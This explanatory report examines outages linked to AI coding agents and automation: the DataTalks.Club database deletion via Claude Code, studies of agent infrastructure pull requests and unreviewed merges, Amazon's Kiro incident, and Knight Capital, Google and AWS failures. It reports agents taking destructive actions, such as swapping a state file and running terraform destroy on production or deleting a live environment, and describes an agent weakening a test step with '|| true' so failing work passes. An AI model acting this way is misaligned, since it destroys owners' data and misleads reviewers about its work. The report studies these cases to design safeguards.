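On 26 February 2026, an agent using Terraform deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online teaching community. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the community, described the accident in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says the deletion is a bit embarrassing because he teaches Terraform.

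Grigorev was using Claude Code to help move another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

At about 10 p.m. Grigorev let the agent run Terraform's plan and apply commands from a new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform had no record of the course platform and began building it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to identify them with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those.

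Meanwhile, Grigorev copied his Terraform folder, including the state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then had trouble deleting the duplicates and said it would use `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created them and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been true with the state file left by the cancelled command, but the one now in place listed the course platform. Grigorev let the command run, and it deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers.

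Fortune (2026) traced the deletion of the live database to a setup mistake on the new laptop, which left Terraform without its state file. The missing file explains the duplicate resources, but it could not by itself have caused the deletion, because Terraform deletes only what its state file lists. The database was deleted because the complete state file was restored just before a destroy command ran. If that file fully replaced the new one, the duplicates were no longer listed, so the command could not have removed them.

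The automatic snapshots disappeared with the database. Grigorev could see in AWS's event log that a backup had run at 2 a.m., but he couldn't open it. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS replied to his new ticket in about 40 minutes. Its staff found a snapshot that his console didn't show and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The recovered data included a table with 1,943,200 rows. As at PocketOS, the customer got his data back only because the host had a copy that he couldn't reach.

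The platform had some of the tools associated with well-engineered core systems, including infrastructure as code and nightly backups. But Grigorev had never fully tested a restore, and he had let the agent run Terraform's plan, apply and destroy commands. Terraform also made the accident worse, because one command removed resources that someone using AWS's website would have had to delete one at a time.

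Grigorev has since moved the state file to AWS's storage service, so it no longer depends on one laptop. This would have prevented the duplicates, but it would not stop a `terraform destroy`, which does the most damage when the state file is complete. Claude's advice to keep the two projects separate would have protected better against that, because a destroy command run for the new website could then have deleted only that website.

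### How agents' infrastructure changes compare with people's

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, examined 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure files in public projects between January 2025 and May 2026. They distinguished disclosed agents from silent ones. Disclosed agents open a pull request from their own account or leave a signature on it. Silent agents' work usually appears under a developer's name and can be recognised only from traces in the commits. Silent agents produced 8.0% of the pull requests and disclosed agents 3.1%. Most of the rest came from people and from older automation, such as bots that update dependencies.

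| | People | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed | 71 | 302 | 247 |
| Changed main.tf, usually a Terraform module's central file | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| Merged | 78.9% | 87.4% | 76.3% |

Agents' changes were about four times as large as people's and more often touched a module's core files, which other configuration may depend on. Silent agents had the highest merge rate overall, but they tended to work in projects that accepted more changes from everyone. Maintainers merged 86.2% of people's changes in projects where silent agents were active, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. Within the same project, maintainers merged silent agents' changes 4.0 percentage points less often than people's.

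Maintainers merged disclosed agents' work at a rate 8.4 percentage points lower than people's when the researchers compared changes of the same type within the same project, using a sample that limited the influence of very active projects. Reviewers may examine work more strictly when they know an agent wrote it, or developers may supervise these agents less. The records rarely give a reason. The researchers read the discussion of 60 agent pull requests that had been closed without merging, and only four of the closures explicitly concerned the use of an agent.

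They also looked for six kinds of design flaw, which they call sustainability smells, such as oversized servers, logs kept indefinitely and too many resources in one file. They paired 2,645 agent changes to AWS configurations with human changes from the same project and period. Of the agents' changes, 10.4% introduced at least one flaw, compared with 10.3% of the human changes. Given the uncertainty in this comparison, the agents' odds of introducing a flaw could plausibly be anywhere from 17% lower than people's to 25% higher.

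The most common flaw by far was the lack of a shared location for the configuration's state file, which also caused the duplicates at DataTalks.Club. It appeared in 7.7% of agents' changes and 7.6% of people's. A simple automatic check could catch it whoever wrote the change.

Merge rates and counts of these flaws don't measure outages. A merge means only that somebody accepted the change. An oversized server wastes money but harms no one. The renamed database in the earlier table would pass all six checks and still lose its data.

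For a closer measure of danger, the researchers had a language model flag changes that could destroy stored data. It flagged about a quarter of agents' migrations and removals and 15% of their refactorings. Overall, it flagged 8.5% of people's changes, 4.5% of silent agents' changes and 1.6% of disclosed agents' changes. The researchers call these labels tentative because their validation sample contained only three such changes. They had better evidence for the labels about permissions. According to those labels, 24% of agents' additions to existing infrastructure gave some person or program broader access.

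### Changes that merge without outside review

Developers often have to change a program and the infrastructure it runs on together. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied these mixed changes in 26,999 pull requests merged in June and July 2025. The pull requests came from the AIDev and MOSAIC-3M datasets, and from open-source projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. About 4.5% of agents' pull requests were mixed. Most of these changed files that control automatic testing and deployment, and fewer than a tenth changed files that define infrastructure, such as Terraform's.

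Mixed changes tend to be large, and large changes take longer to merge whatever they contain. To separate the effect of size from the effect of mixing, the researchers paired each mixed change with one that touched only application code. Both changes had to come from the same agent, affect the same kind of code and use the same family of languages, and either both or neither had to include tests. Among the candidates that qualified, the researchers chose the one whose number of application files was closest to that of the mixed change. They dropped about 30% of the mixed changes because they had no close match, which left 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M.

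In AIDev, mixed changes took 3.24 times as long to merge, after further adjustment for size and project popularity. Their median time was 16.6 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the changes they were paired with. But the median difference within a pair was only about 50 minutes, so a minority of very slow merges probably accounts for much of the gap. MOSAIC-3M showed no significant delay, though its 80 pairs may have been too few to detect one.

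Soualhi and Suleiman present the delay as causal, but the two changes in a pair could come from different projects. If mixed changes are more common in projects with slow reviewers, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the infrastructure files. This could matter a good deal, because in Barrak and colleagues' data the silent agents were ahead of people overall but behind them when compared within projects. Soualhi and Suleiman also could not match changes by purpose or by the skill of the developer directing the agent.

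In AIDev, 43.1% of agents' mixed changes merged without any comment or review from anyone but the author. In MOSAIC-3M, the share was 56.2% for agents and 19.0% for people. Half of the agents' mixed changes without outside comment or review merged within about 31 minutes. A maintainer may have read some of the changes without commenting, and the developers directing the agents may have checked them carefully. Still, agents' application-only changes merged without outside review at similar rates (47.2% in AIDev and 42.5% in MOSAIC-3M), so the presence of infrastructure files did not reliably make anyone more careful.

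Among contributors with no formal role in a project, 63.6% of agents' pull requests received an outside review, compared with 82.7% of people's, so project owners approving their own agents' work doesn't fully explain the difference between agents and people. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved especially quickly.

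An unreviewed change to the testing files is particularly dangerous because those files decide whether the change passes. Suppose an agent cannot get a test to pass and edits the instruction that runs the tests:

```yaml
# before
- run: pytest tests/

# after
- run: pytest tests/ || true
```

An agent can weaken a check by adding characters to a test step that make it succeed even if every test fails. The pull request then shows a green tick, and a maintainer in a hurry may merge it. Soualhi and Suleiman call this a circular verification failure. They measured how often agents' mixed changes merged without review, but not how often an agent had weakened a check.

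The testing system may also hold passwords for production. Anyone who can edit its instructions may then be able to use those passwords, in an attack called poisoned pipeline execution. An agent could misuse them in the same way by accident, even if it had no direct access to production.

### Twice the changes, fewer careful reviews

Inside companies, reviewers are also struggling to keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this growth had causes other than AI. By comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowing for changes that affected everyone, the researchers estimate that AI raised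 output to about 1.5 times its previous level.

The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that comments also became rarer at 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, the number of human comments per line had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes.

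Yet He and colleagues' company reverted the same share of changes as before. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that the company's systems stayed as reliable. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer still rose about 1.4-fold because there were so many more changes, and yearly harm depends on the total rather than the share. Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody noticed or that could not be undone by restoring old code. The DataTalks.Club deletion would not have counted, since `terraform destroy` changed no code.

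The gains were also smaller in old software. In repositories created before 2022, AI raised a developer's output by an estimated 12%, which was not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones. The newer repositories used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. A company that uses agents to speed up work on its legacy systems may therefore take on the risk for little benefit.

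Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that survey respondents who used AI more also reported more instability, meaning changes that fail or need unplanned fixes. It is the latest annual report on how teams build and release software from DORA, a research programme at Google. RedMonk (2025) quotes the report's finding that AI adoption is "currently associated with increasing instability". In *DORA 2025*, DORA's Nathen Harvey summarises the result as higher throughput but often lower stability.

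The revert rate can stay flat while instability rises, because teams often repair a failed change with another change instead of reverting it. Such failures add to DORA's measure but not to a revert rate. The data sources also differ, as DORA surveyed people at many companies in mid-2025, while He and colleagues used the records of one company with generous AI budgets. The survey cannot establish that AI caused the instability, and the company may not be typical.

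Newer vendor figures appear to conflict. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the testing company CircleCI's newsletter, reports that by August 2026 the success rate of automated checks on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low. But Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* cites a 2026 Faros AI report in which the chance of an incident per merged change more than tripled. Both findings could be true, since passing checks before release doesn't guarantee a stable service. The Faros figure deserves caution because it is second-hand and comes from a company that sells software for measuring development teams.

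### Controls for infrastructure changes

When reviewers cannot read everything carefully, a company should decide in advance which changes they must read. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend path-based approval, in which the location of a changed file determines who has to approve it. On GitHub, a team lists the locations in a file called CODEOWNERS and sets the repository to require those people's approval:

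```text
/.github/workflows/    @platform-team
/.github/CODEOWNERS    @platform-team
/terraform/            @platform-team
```

The first line covers the testing and deployment instructions. The second covers the approval rules themselves, because otherwise an agent could remove a rule in one pull request and exploit its absence in the next. The team also has to turn off automatic merging for these locations and require approval from someone other than the author. If an agent has its own account, the approver should also not be the developer who gave it the task.

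A rule based on where a change is made is more dependable than one based on whether an agent made it. In Barrak and colleagues' data, pull requests from silent agents outnumbered those from disclosed agents by 2.6 to 1, so a rule triggered by an agent's account would miss most of the agents' work. A location rule would also require a manageable amount of review. In Soualhi and Suleiman's data, only 9 to 10% of agents' merged pull requests touched infrastructure, so reviewers could examine those changes closely and leave more of the rest to automated checks.

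For Terraform, reviewers should approve the plan as well as the code. A renamed database looks harmless in the code, but the plan shows that Terraform will delete the database. A team can save the plan to a file, have someone approve it, and then apply that file. Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if the state has changed since it was made. Grigorev realised something was wrong when he saw how many resources Terraform was creating, which shows that reading the list of changes can catch a mistake, but by then the apply was already running.

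Agents make large changes, which produce long Terraform plans that reviewers may only skim. Terraform can output the plan in a machine-readable format, so a simple script can stop any plan that deletes or replaces a database and send it to a senior engineer. The script should follow fixed rules and run from a location that the agent cannot edit. A language model could help explain the plan, but it shouldn't be able to approve it.

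Deletion protection provides a second barrier if a bad plan gets through. AWS can refuse to delete a database until someone turns the protection off, and Terraform has a setting that rejects any plan to destroy a particular resource. Grigorev now uses both. He notes that someone can still remove the protections from the command line, so an agent's credentials shouldn't include permission to do that. Terraform's setting also disappears if an agent deletes the resource's whole entry from the configuration, so AWS's protection is the more important of the two. Even with both in place, teams still need backups that the agent cannot delete.

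The strongest control is to use separate credentials for planning changes and applying them. An agent can write configuration and run `terraform plan` with a credential that can only read the cloud account. A deployment system holds the credential that can make changes, and uses it only after someone has approved the plan and the code has merged. The deployment system must not expose this credential to tests of unmerged pull requests, or an agent could reach it by editing the test instructions. Read access also needs care, because state files often contain database passwords in plain text.

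In the Rootly interview, Grigorev argues that limiting an agent's access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. In his own case, blocking `terraform destroy` would still have left the agent able to delete resources through AWS's command-line tool, as it had already been doing. A read-only credential would have blocked both routes, though Grigorev would then have had to delete the duplicates himself.

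Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs every Terraform command by hand. This is practical for one person with a few projects, but a company with hundreds of infrastructure changes a week would need its deployment system to apply them. A one-person project has no second person to approve changes, so it depends more on deletion protection, restricted credentials and tested backups. Grigorev's system now restores the latest backup into a new database every night and runs a query to check that it works.

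## The Amazon outages of 2025 and 2026

Many companies follow the advice that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, publishes on staged releases and rollback, so Amazon ought to be well placed to use agents safely. But in December 2025 an AWS service failed after engineers let an AI agent make changes. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site, which a different part of the company runs, had several serious outages, and an AI tool played some part in at least one. The Financial Times reported on both episodes from internal documents and unnamed employees. Amazon disputes much of this reporting but has published only short rebuttals. (AWS's much larger outage of October 2025 had nothing to do with AI coding tools. It came from an error in the system that translates web addresses, as PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out.)

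### Kiro and Cost Explorer

In mid-December, Cost Explorer, the tool AWS customers use to see what they are spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours, and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the summary in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AI tools at AWS had the same permissions as the engineers using them. The engineers had also not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

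Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The engineer's permissions were broader than expected. Amazon also said that no customers had contacted it about the interruption and that it had since made peer review mandatory for production access. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

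Employees also described an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. Amazon called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The Cost Explorer failure did little harm. Customers in one region could not look up their spending, but their servers and databases kept running, and nobody has reported lost data. AWS is core infrastructure for the companies that use it, but Cost Explorer is a peripheral service, so the failure is weak evidence about how agents would perform on core systems. It is better evidence about permissions, because AWS appears to have allowed roughly what Google forbids in its live systems, which is letting agents work under their developers' standing credentials.

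### Was the cause the agent or its permissions?

Amazon's explanation, which blames the role, is compatible with the newspaper's because the agent's choice could also have been a cause. If the employees' account is right, the role could delete a live environment, no second person had to approve the deletion, and the agent chose to delete the environment instead of making a smaller repair. If any one of these had been different, Cost Explorer would probably have kept working.

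Engineers who practise infrastructure as code often delete and rebuild a faulty test environment instead of searching for the fault, which is fine because no customer is using it. On a live service, a careful engineer would usually build the replacement first and then switch customers over. Nobody has published a log that explains why Kiro deleted first.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Another tool or a person could have had the same permissions, but that doesn't establish how often an agent would use them this way. In an invented example, 5% of tasks run under a role that is too broad, a person deletes a live environment in one task out of 100,000, and an agent does so in one out of 10,000.

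| | Outages per million tasks done by people | Outages per million tasks done by agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of tasks have too broad a role | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.5% of tasks have too broad a role | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Correcting the roles is a good place to start because it prevents nine-tenths of the outages in both columns. On these figures, though, the agents are still ten times as dangerous as the people. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither the company nor the employees gave any rates, so the real ratio could be above or below one.

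Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, but has not said whether Kiro asked in this case or somebody had turned the requests off. If Kiro asked, somebody approved the deletion and "user error" describes much of what went wrong; otherwise, the agent made the final decision itself.

The Decoder finds the new safeguards hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the problem was simply user error. This objection is weak, because peer review for production access restricts people as much as agents, and a company that really believed its permissions were at fault might well introduce it.

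### The outages on the shopping site

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the longest, on Thursday 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details for about six hours. Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports, received more than 22,000 of them (Fortune, 2026). Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

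The following Tuesday, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's technology, held a meeting to review the outages. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a recent trend of incidents. Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The newspaper, which saw two versions of the note, later reported that someone had removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

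Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS, and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

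These statements conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who types a command because an AI tool suggested it has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. The trend in Treadwell's documents also went back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's denial covered a few outages within about a week, so the denial could be true even if AI had contributed to incidents in the autumn. The sign-off rule is harder to reconcile, unless Treadwell proposed it and the company then dropped it.

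| | Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Shopping site, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed** | The service failed in one region in China. An engineer had excessive permissions and was using an AI tool. | The site had several outages in about a week. Before one of them, an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool. |
| **Disputed** | Whether the AI tool was a cause, and whether AWS had a second such incident | How much AI contributed to the wider trend, and whether Amazon introduced a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes |
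| **Unknown** | What Kiro deleted, why, and whether anyone approved it | Which incidents the briefing note referred to, and what the bad advice was |

### The 90-day reset

Business Insider, citing internal documents, reported that Amazon was also starting a 90-day "code safety reset". According to NDTV's summary, it covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* mentions ordering and payments among them. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* adds that the systems' owners and their directors and vice-presidents had to audit all changes to production code in their organisations.

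As described, these controls depended on which system an engineer was changing and applied whether or not AI had helped. Amazon could therefore have introduced all of them and still truthfully denied adding an approval rule for engineers who use AI. Like path-based approval, they work even when engineers don't disclose that they used AI.

The internal documents reportedly gave different causes for the two main outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon's AI tool Q contributed to the error. This is probably the incident in which the engineer followed the outdated wiki. The longer outage, on 5 March, reportedly happened after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. If so, it was a failure of change control, and nothing in these accounts connects it to AI. However, the accounts are second-hand, and The Indian Express dates the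 six-hour outage to 2 March. The figures for lost orders that several outlets printed come from the same unpublished documents, so nobody outside Amazon can check how the company counted them.

The explanation for 5 March is plausible, because a fault that stops customers checking out should be obvious well within the hour that Amazon's pipelines typically wait after deploying to the first machine. Either the change skipped the early stages or the fault appeared only once the change had spread. In the first case, an approval rule would help only if the deployment system blocked unapproved releases. Otherwise, an engineer could bypass the rule during a busy week, leaving the site about as exposed as before.

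If the reset began in the week of the meeting, it ended in early June. Amazon has published no results. Even a sharp fall in outages would be hard to interpret, because the reset followed an unusually bad week and the next weeks would probably have been better anyway. A fairer test would compare the 335 systems with similar systems outside the reset over the same 90 days.

### Bad advice from an old wiki page

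Engineers use an internal wiki to share instructions, such as how to restart a service safely. When a service changes, its page may not be updated, and no test fails when a page is out of date, so experienced staff learn which pages to ignore.

AI tools that answer questions from a wiki commonly search for pages whose text resembles the question and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. An old page can match a question as well as a new one. The answer may also leave out details that would have led an engineer to doubt the page, such as the date of the last edit or a colleague's comment that the procedure has changed.

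Amazon hasn't described the advice its engineer followed, so this example is invented. A shopping site keeps copies of prices in a cache, a fast store that saves it from looking up each price in a database. In 2021 the cache handled half of all price requests, and somebody wrote on a wiki that engineers should empty it after certain updates. Emptying it doubled the load on the database for a few minutes, which was manageable. By 2026 the cache handles 95% of requests. Emptying it now sends the database 20 times its usual load, and the database fails.

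Even excellent tests and canary releases would not help the site in this example, because the engineer changed no code and released nothing. The site's software may be well engineered, but its operating instructions no longer describe how the system works, which is one of the main weaknesses of a legacy system. An AI tool makes this weakness worse by showing the old page to people who would otherwise never have found it.

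Staff cuts can also make outdated pages more dangerous, because the people who knew which ones were wrong may have left. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. The company denies that the cuts led to more outages, and no public evidence connects the cuts to the wiki incident.

Amazon says that the cause of the incident was unrelated to AI. An engineer who read the page directly could have made the same mistake. But if, without the tool, the engineer would not have found the page or would have noticed how old it was, the tool was a necessary part of the failure, just as Kiro's choice may have been in December. People who are more willing to trust agents with core systems expect those systems to limit the damage from such mistakes, but Amazon admits that its systems allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have".

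Amazon has updated its internal guidance, which should prevent this mistake. To prevent similar ones, a company could have the AI tool show each source page's date and owner, and hide pages that nobody has confirmed in the past year. It could also replace risky written procedures with scripts. A script for emptying the cache could first check what share of requests the cache is answering, and stop if the database could not handle them. This would protect the site whether the instruction came from a wiki, an AI tool or a colleague with outdated information.

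### What senior sign-off can and cannot do

A senior engineer who knew the site would probably stop a colleague from emptying the cache. Experienced reviewers are valuable for this kind of mistake because the danger comes from how the system behaves under load, which isn't visible in the text of the change. They can also ask why a minor repair requires deleting a whole environment.

But reviewers can stop only the changes that engineers submit for review. An engineer who runs a command on an AI tool's advice may not think of it as an AI-assisted change. Even for code, the rule would depend on engineers saying when they had used AI, and many don't.

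Faulty code can also look correct. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, described AI-written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's own system. It might have passed a quick review, and Loker says it would have taken down the production database.

The reported rule also leaves out senior engineers' own changes. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, senior engineers shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones. They are better at spotting an agent's mistakes, but they often have broader permissions, and an agent that inherits those permissions can do more damage. Nobody has said how senior the engineer using Kiro was, so the rule might not have applied to the Cost Explorer change.

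Review takes a lot of senior engineers' time. Suppose a team has two senior engineers, and eight other engineers who each make 40 AI-assisted changes a month. At 15 minutes per review, the 320 changes take 80 hours, or a quarter of the senior engineers' working time. If AI doubles the number of changes, review takes half their time, unless they start to skim. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression, but approval from someone who hasn't read the change gives the team false confidence.

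Targets for using AI can add to the load. Amazon reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week (Jacobs, *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*). In a memo to its engineers published in October 2026, Amazon conceded that measures such as AI adoption and the number of code changes are "deeply flawed", but said they still correlate well with the results that matter (*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, introduced by Terkowitz, 2026). Teams credited for the number of changes they make have a reason to want quick approvals.

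A good staged release reduces risk more than even a careful reviewer does. In the invented figures for the payments service, a change that reached everyone at once had an expected harm of $10,000. A senior reviewer who caught four out of five of the remaining faults would reduce this to $2,000, while the canary reduced it to $6.25. A second reviewer could catch more faults, but would help less if both reviewers tended to overlook the same ones or if each relied on the other to read closely.

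A canary would not have helped with Cost Explorer if Kiro deleted the environment in a single step. Sign-off might not have helped either, because a senior engineer could have approved a configuration repair and Kiro could then have deleted the environment under the same role. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to approve the exact action, and Kiro would need a role that allowed nothing else.

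If the role had not had permission to delete the live environment, AWS would have refused the request without anyone having to read it. Amazon could then save its senior engineers' attention for changes that need powerful permissions and can't be rolled out in stages, such as altering a database that the whole site shares.

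## Outages caused by automation without AI

Large systems also fail when ordinary software changes them. These failures are better documented than Amazon's AI-related incidents because a regulator or the company itself has published an account, often minute by minute. They also test the argument for trusting agents with core systems, which depends on staged releases and rollback. Google, AWS and Cloudflare have both safeguards, yet each had a major outage in 2025. AI is not listed as a cause in any of the official accounts.

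### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

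Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders for the stock exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending small orders once they had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send orders without limit if anything switched it on again.

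In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Programmers meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and they reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker that travels with an order. What the flag did therefore depended on which code a server had:

| | Server with the old code | Server with the new code |
|---|---|---|
| Order without the flag | Normal routing | Normal routing |
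| Order with the flag | Power Peg sends orders without stopping | The order joins the new programme |

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. Although the staged installation resembled a canary release, it could not reveal the mistake because no flagged orders arrived until the programme opened on 1 August.

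That morning seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them because staff did not normally read that kind of message.

Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused flagged orders to start Power Peg on those servers too.

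The router had poor controls even though it carried roughly 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. The group that ran it had no written procedure for releasing code, although other groups at Knight did. Nothing compared the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it. The account that collected the unexplained shares had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it, and the positions grew to several billion dollars.

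### When rollback makes an outage worse

Undoing the latest change is usually a good first response, because the previous version worked the day before. But a rollback restores only the code. Knight's old version had worked while no orders carried the flag, and on 1 August some did. Removing the new code from seven servers left them handling flagged orders with the old code, which moved them from the bottom right cell of the table to the bottom left. Knight's staff would have been safer stopping the flagged orders first, or disconnecting the router from the market. The SEC found that they had no guidance on when to disconnect it.

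Rollback is unsafe whenever something outside the code has changed in a way the old version cannot handle. Other programs may now send messages that the old version misreads, as at Knight, or the new version may have stored data that the old one cannot hold, such as Google's 64-bit IDs. A team can look for these problems before a release by running the new version on a test system for a while, reinstalling the old version, and sending it the new kind of input. At Knight, this rehearsal would probably have set off Power Peg on the test system, where it could do no harm.

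A rollback is also a change, so a team can release it in stages. If Knight had removed the new code from one server and counted the orders it sent, staff would have learned that the rollback was making things worse before they touched the other six. Disconnecting the router would have been even better, because the loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. Giving every new function a new flag and deleting unused code in a separate release would have removed the danger beforehand.

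Knight had a warning ten months earlier, when a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only a repeat of that exact problem. Whether a repair prevents more than that is a useful test of what companies promise after an outage.

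### Google Cloud: a blank field copied worldwide

Google's outage on 12 June 2025 also began with code that had passed through a staged release without running. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a Google customer's status page, reproduces Google's full incident report. The program that failed, Service Control, checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released the new version region by region. But the new code would run only when a policy required it, and no policy did yet.

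At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change that called for the new code entered the database with some fields left blank by mistake. Because quotas apply worldwide, the database copied the change to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the policy, crashed on the blank fields, restarted and crashed again.

The new code did not handle blank fields. It also lacked a feature flag, which Google would have used to turn the check on gradually, starting with its own internal projects. Google writes that with a flag it would have caught the fault in staging.

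The new check did have an off switch, which Google calls a red button. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25, and finished sending it out within 40. Smaller regions then began to recover. In one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read, and recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random time before each retry, and longer after each failure, but Service Control did not. Google's public status page was also down, so the company first notified customers about an hour after the crashes began.

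Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that it would keep serving requests if one of its checks broke. It also promised to keep new functions in critical programs off by default, and to copy global data in steps, with time to detect problems, even when the business urgently wanted the data everywhere. These repairs are broader than Knight's because they apply to more than the one blank field.

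Google was evidently still not using staged release for all its systems the following year. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted all the Gemini models on its Vertex AI service for nearly two hours, according to Google Cloud's incident feed. Google rolled the change back and promised to add mandatory validation checkpoints to its rollouts.

### AWS: an empty address record

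On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS's automation emptied the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. DNS translates names into the numerical addresses that programs use to find one another on a network, so customers' programs and the many AWS services that depend on DynamoDB could no longer connect to it.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the way two kinds of program shared the work. A Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three Enactors, in separate availability zones, put the plans into effect. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in place. It then worked through the list of addresses, which normally took little time. That night one Enactor was unusually slow, and the following happened (the plan numbers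 are invented):

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in DynamoDB's record |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9 | | 9 |
| Keeps retrying other addresses | Applies plan 50 | 50 |
| Reaches this record and applies plan 10 | Starts deleting old plans | 10 |
| | Deletes plan 10 because it is so old | None |

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process finishes first. The slow Enactor's write was in effect an accidental rollback. Repeating the check at the moment of writing would have prevented it, as would a rule against deleting a plan still in use. Once the active plan was deleted, no Enactor could apply a new one, so engineers had to restore the record by hand.

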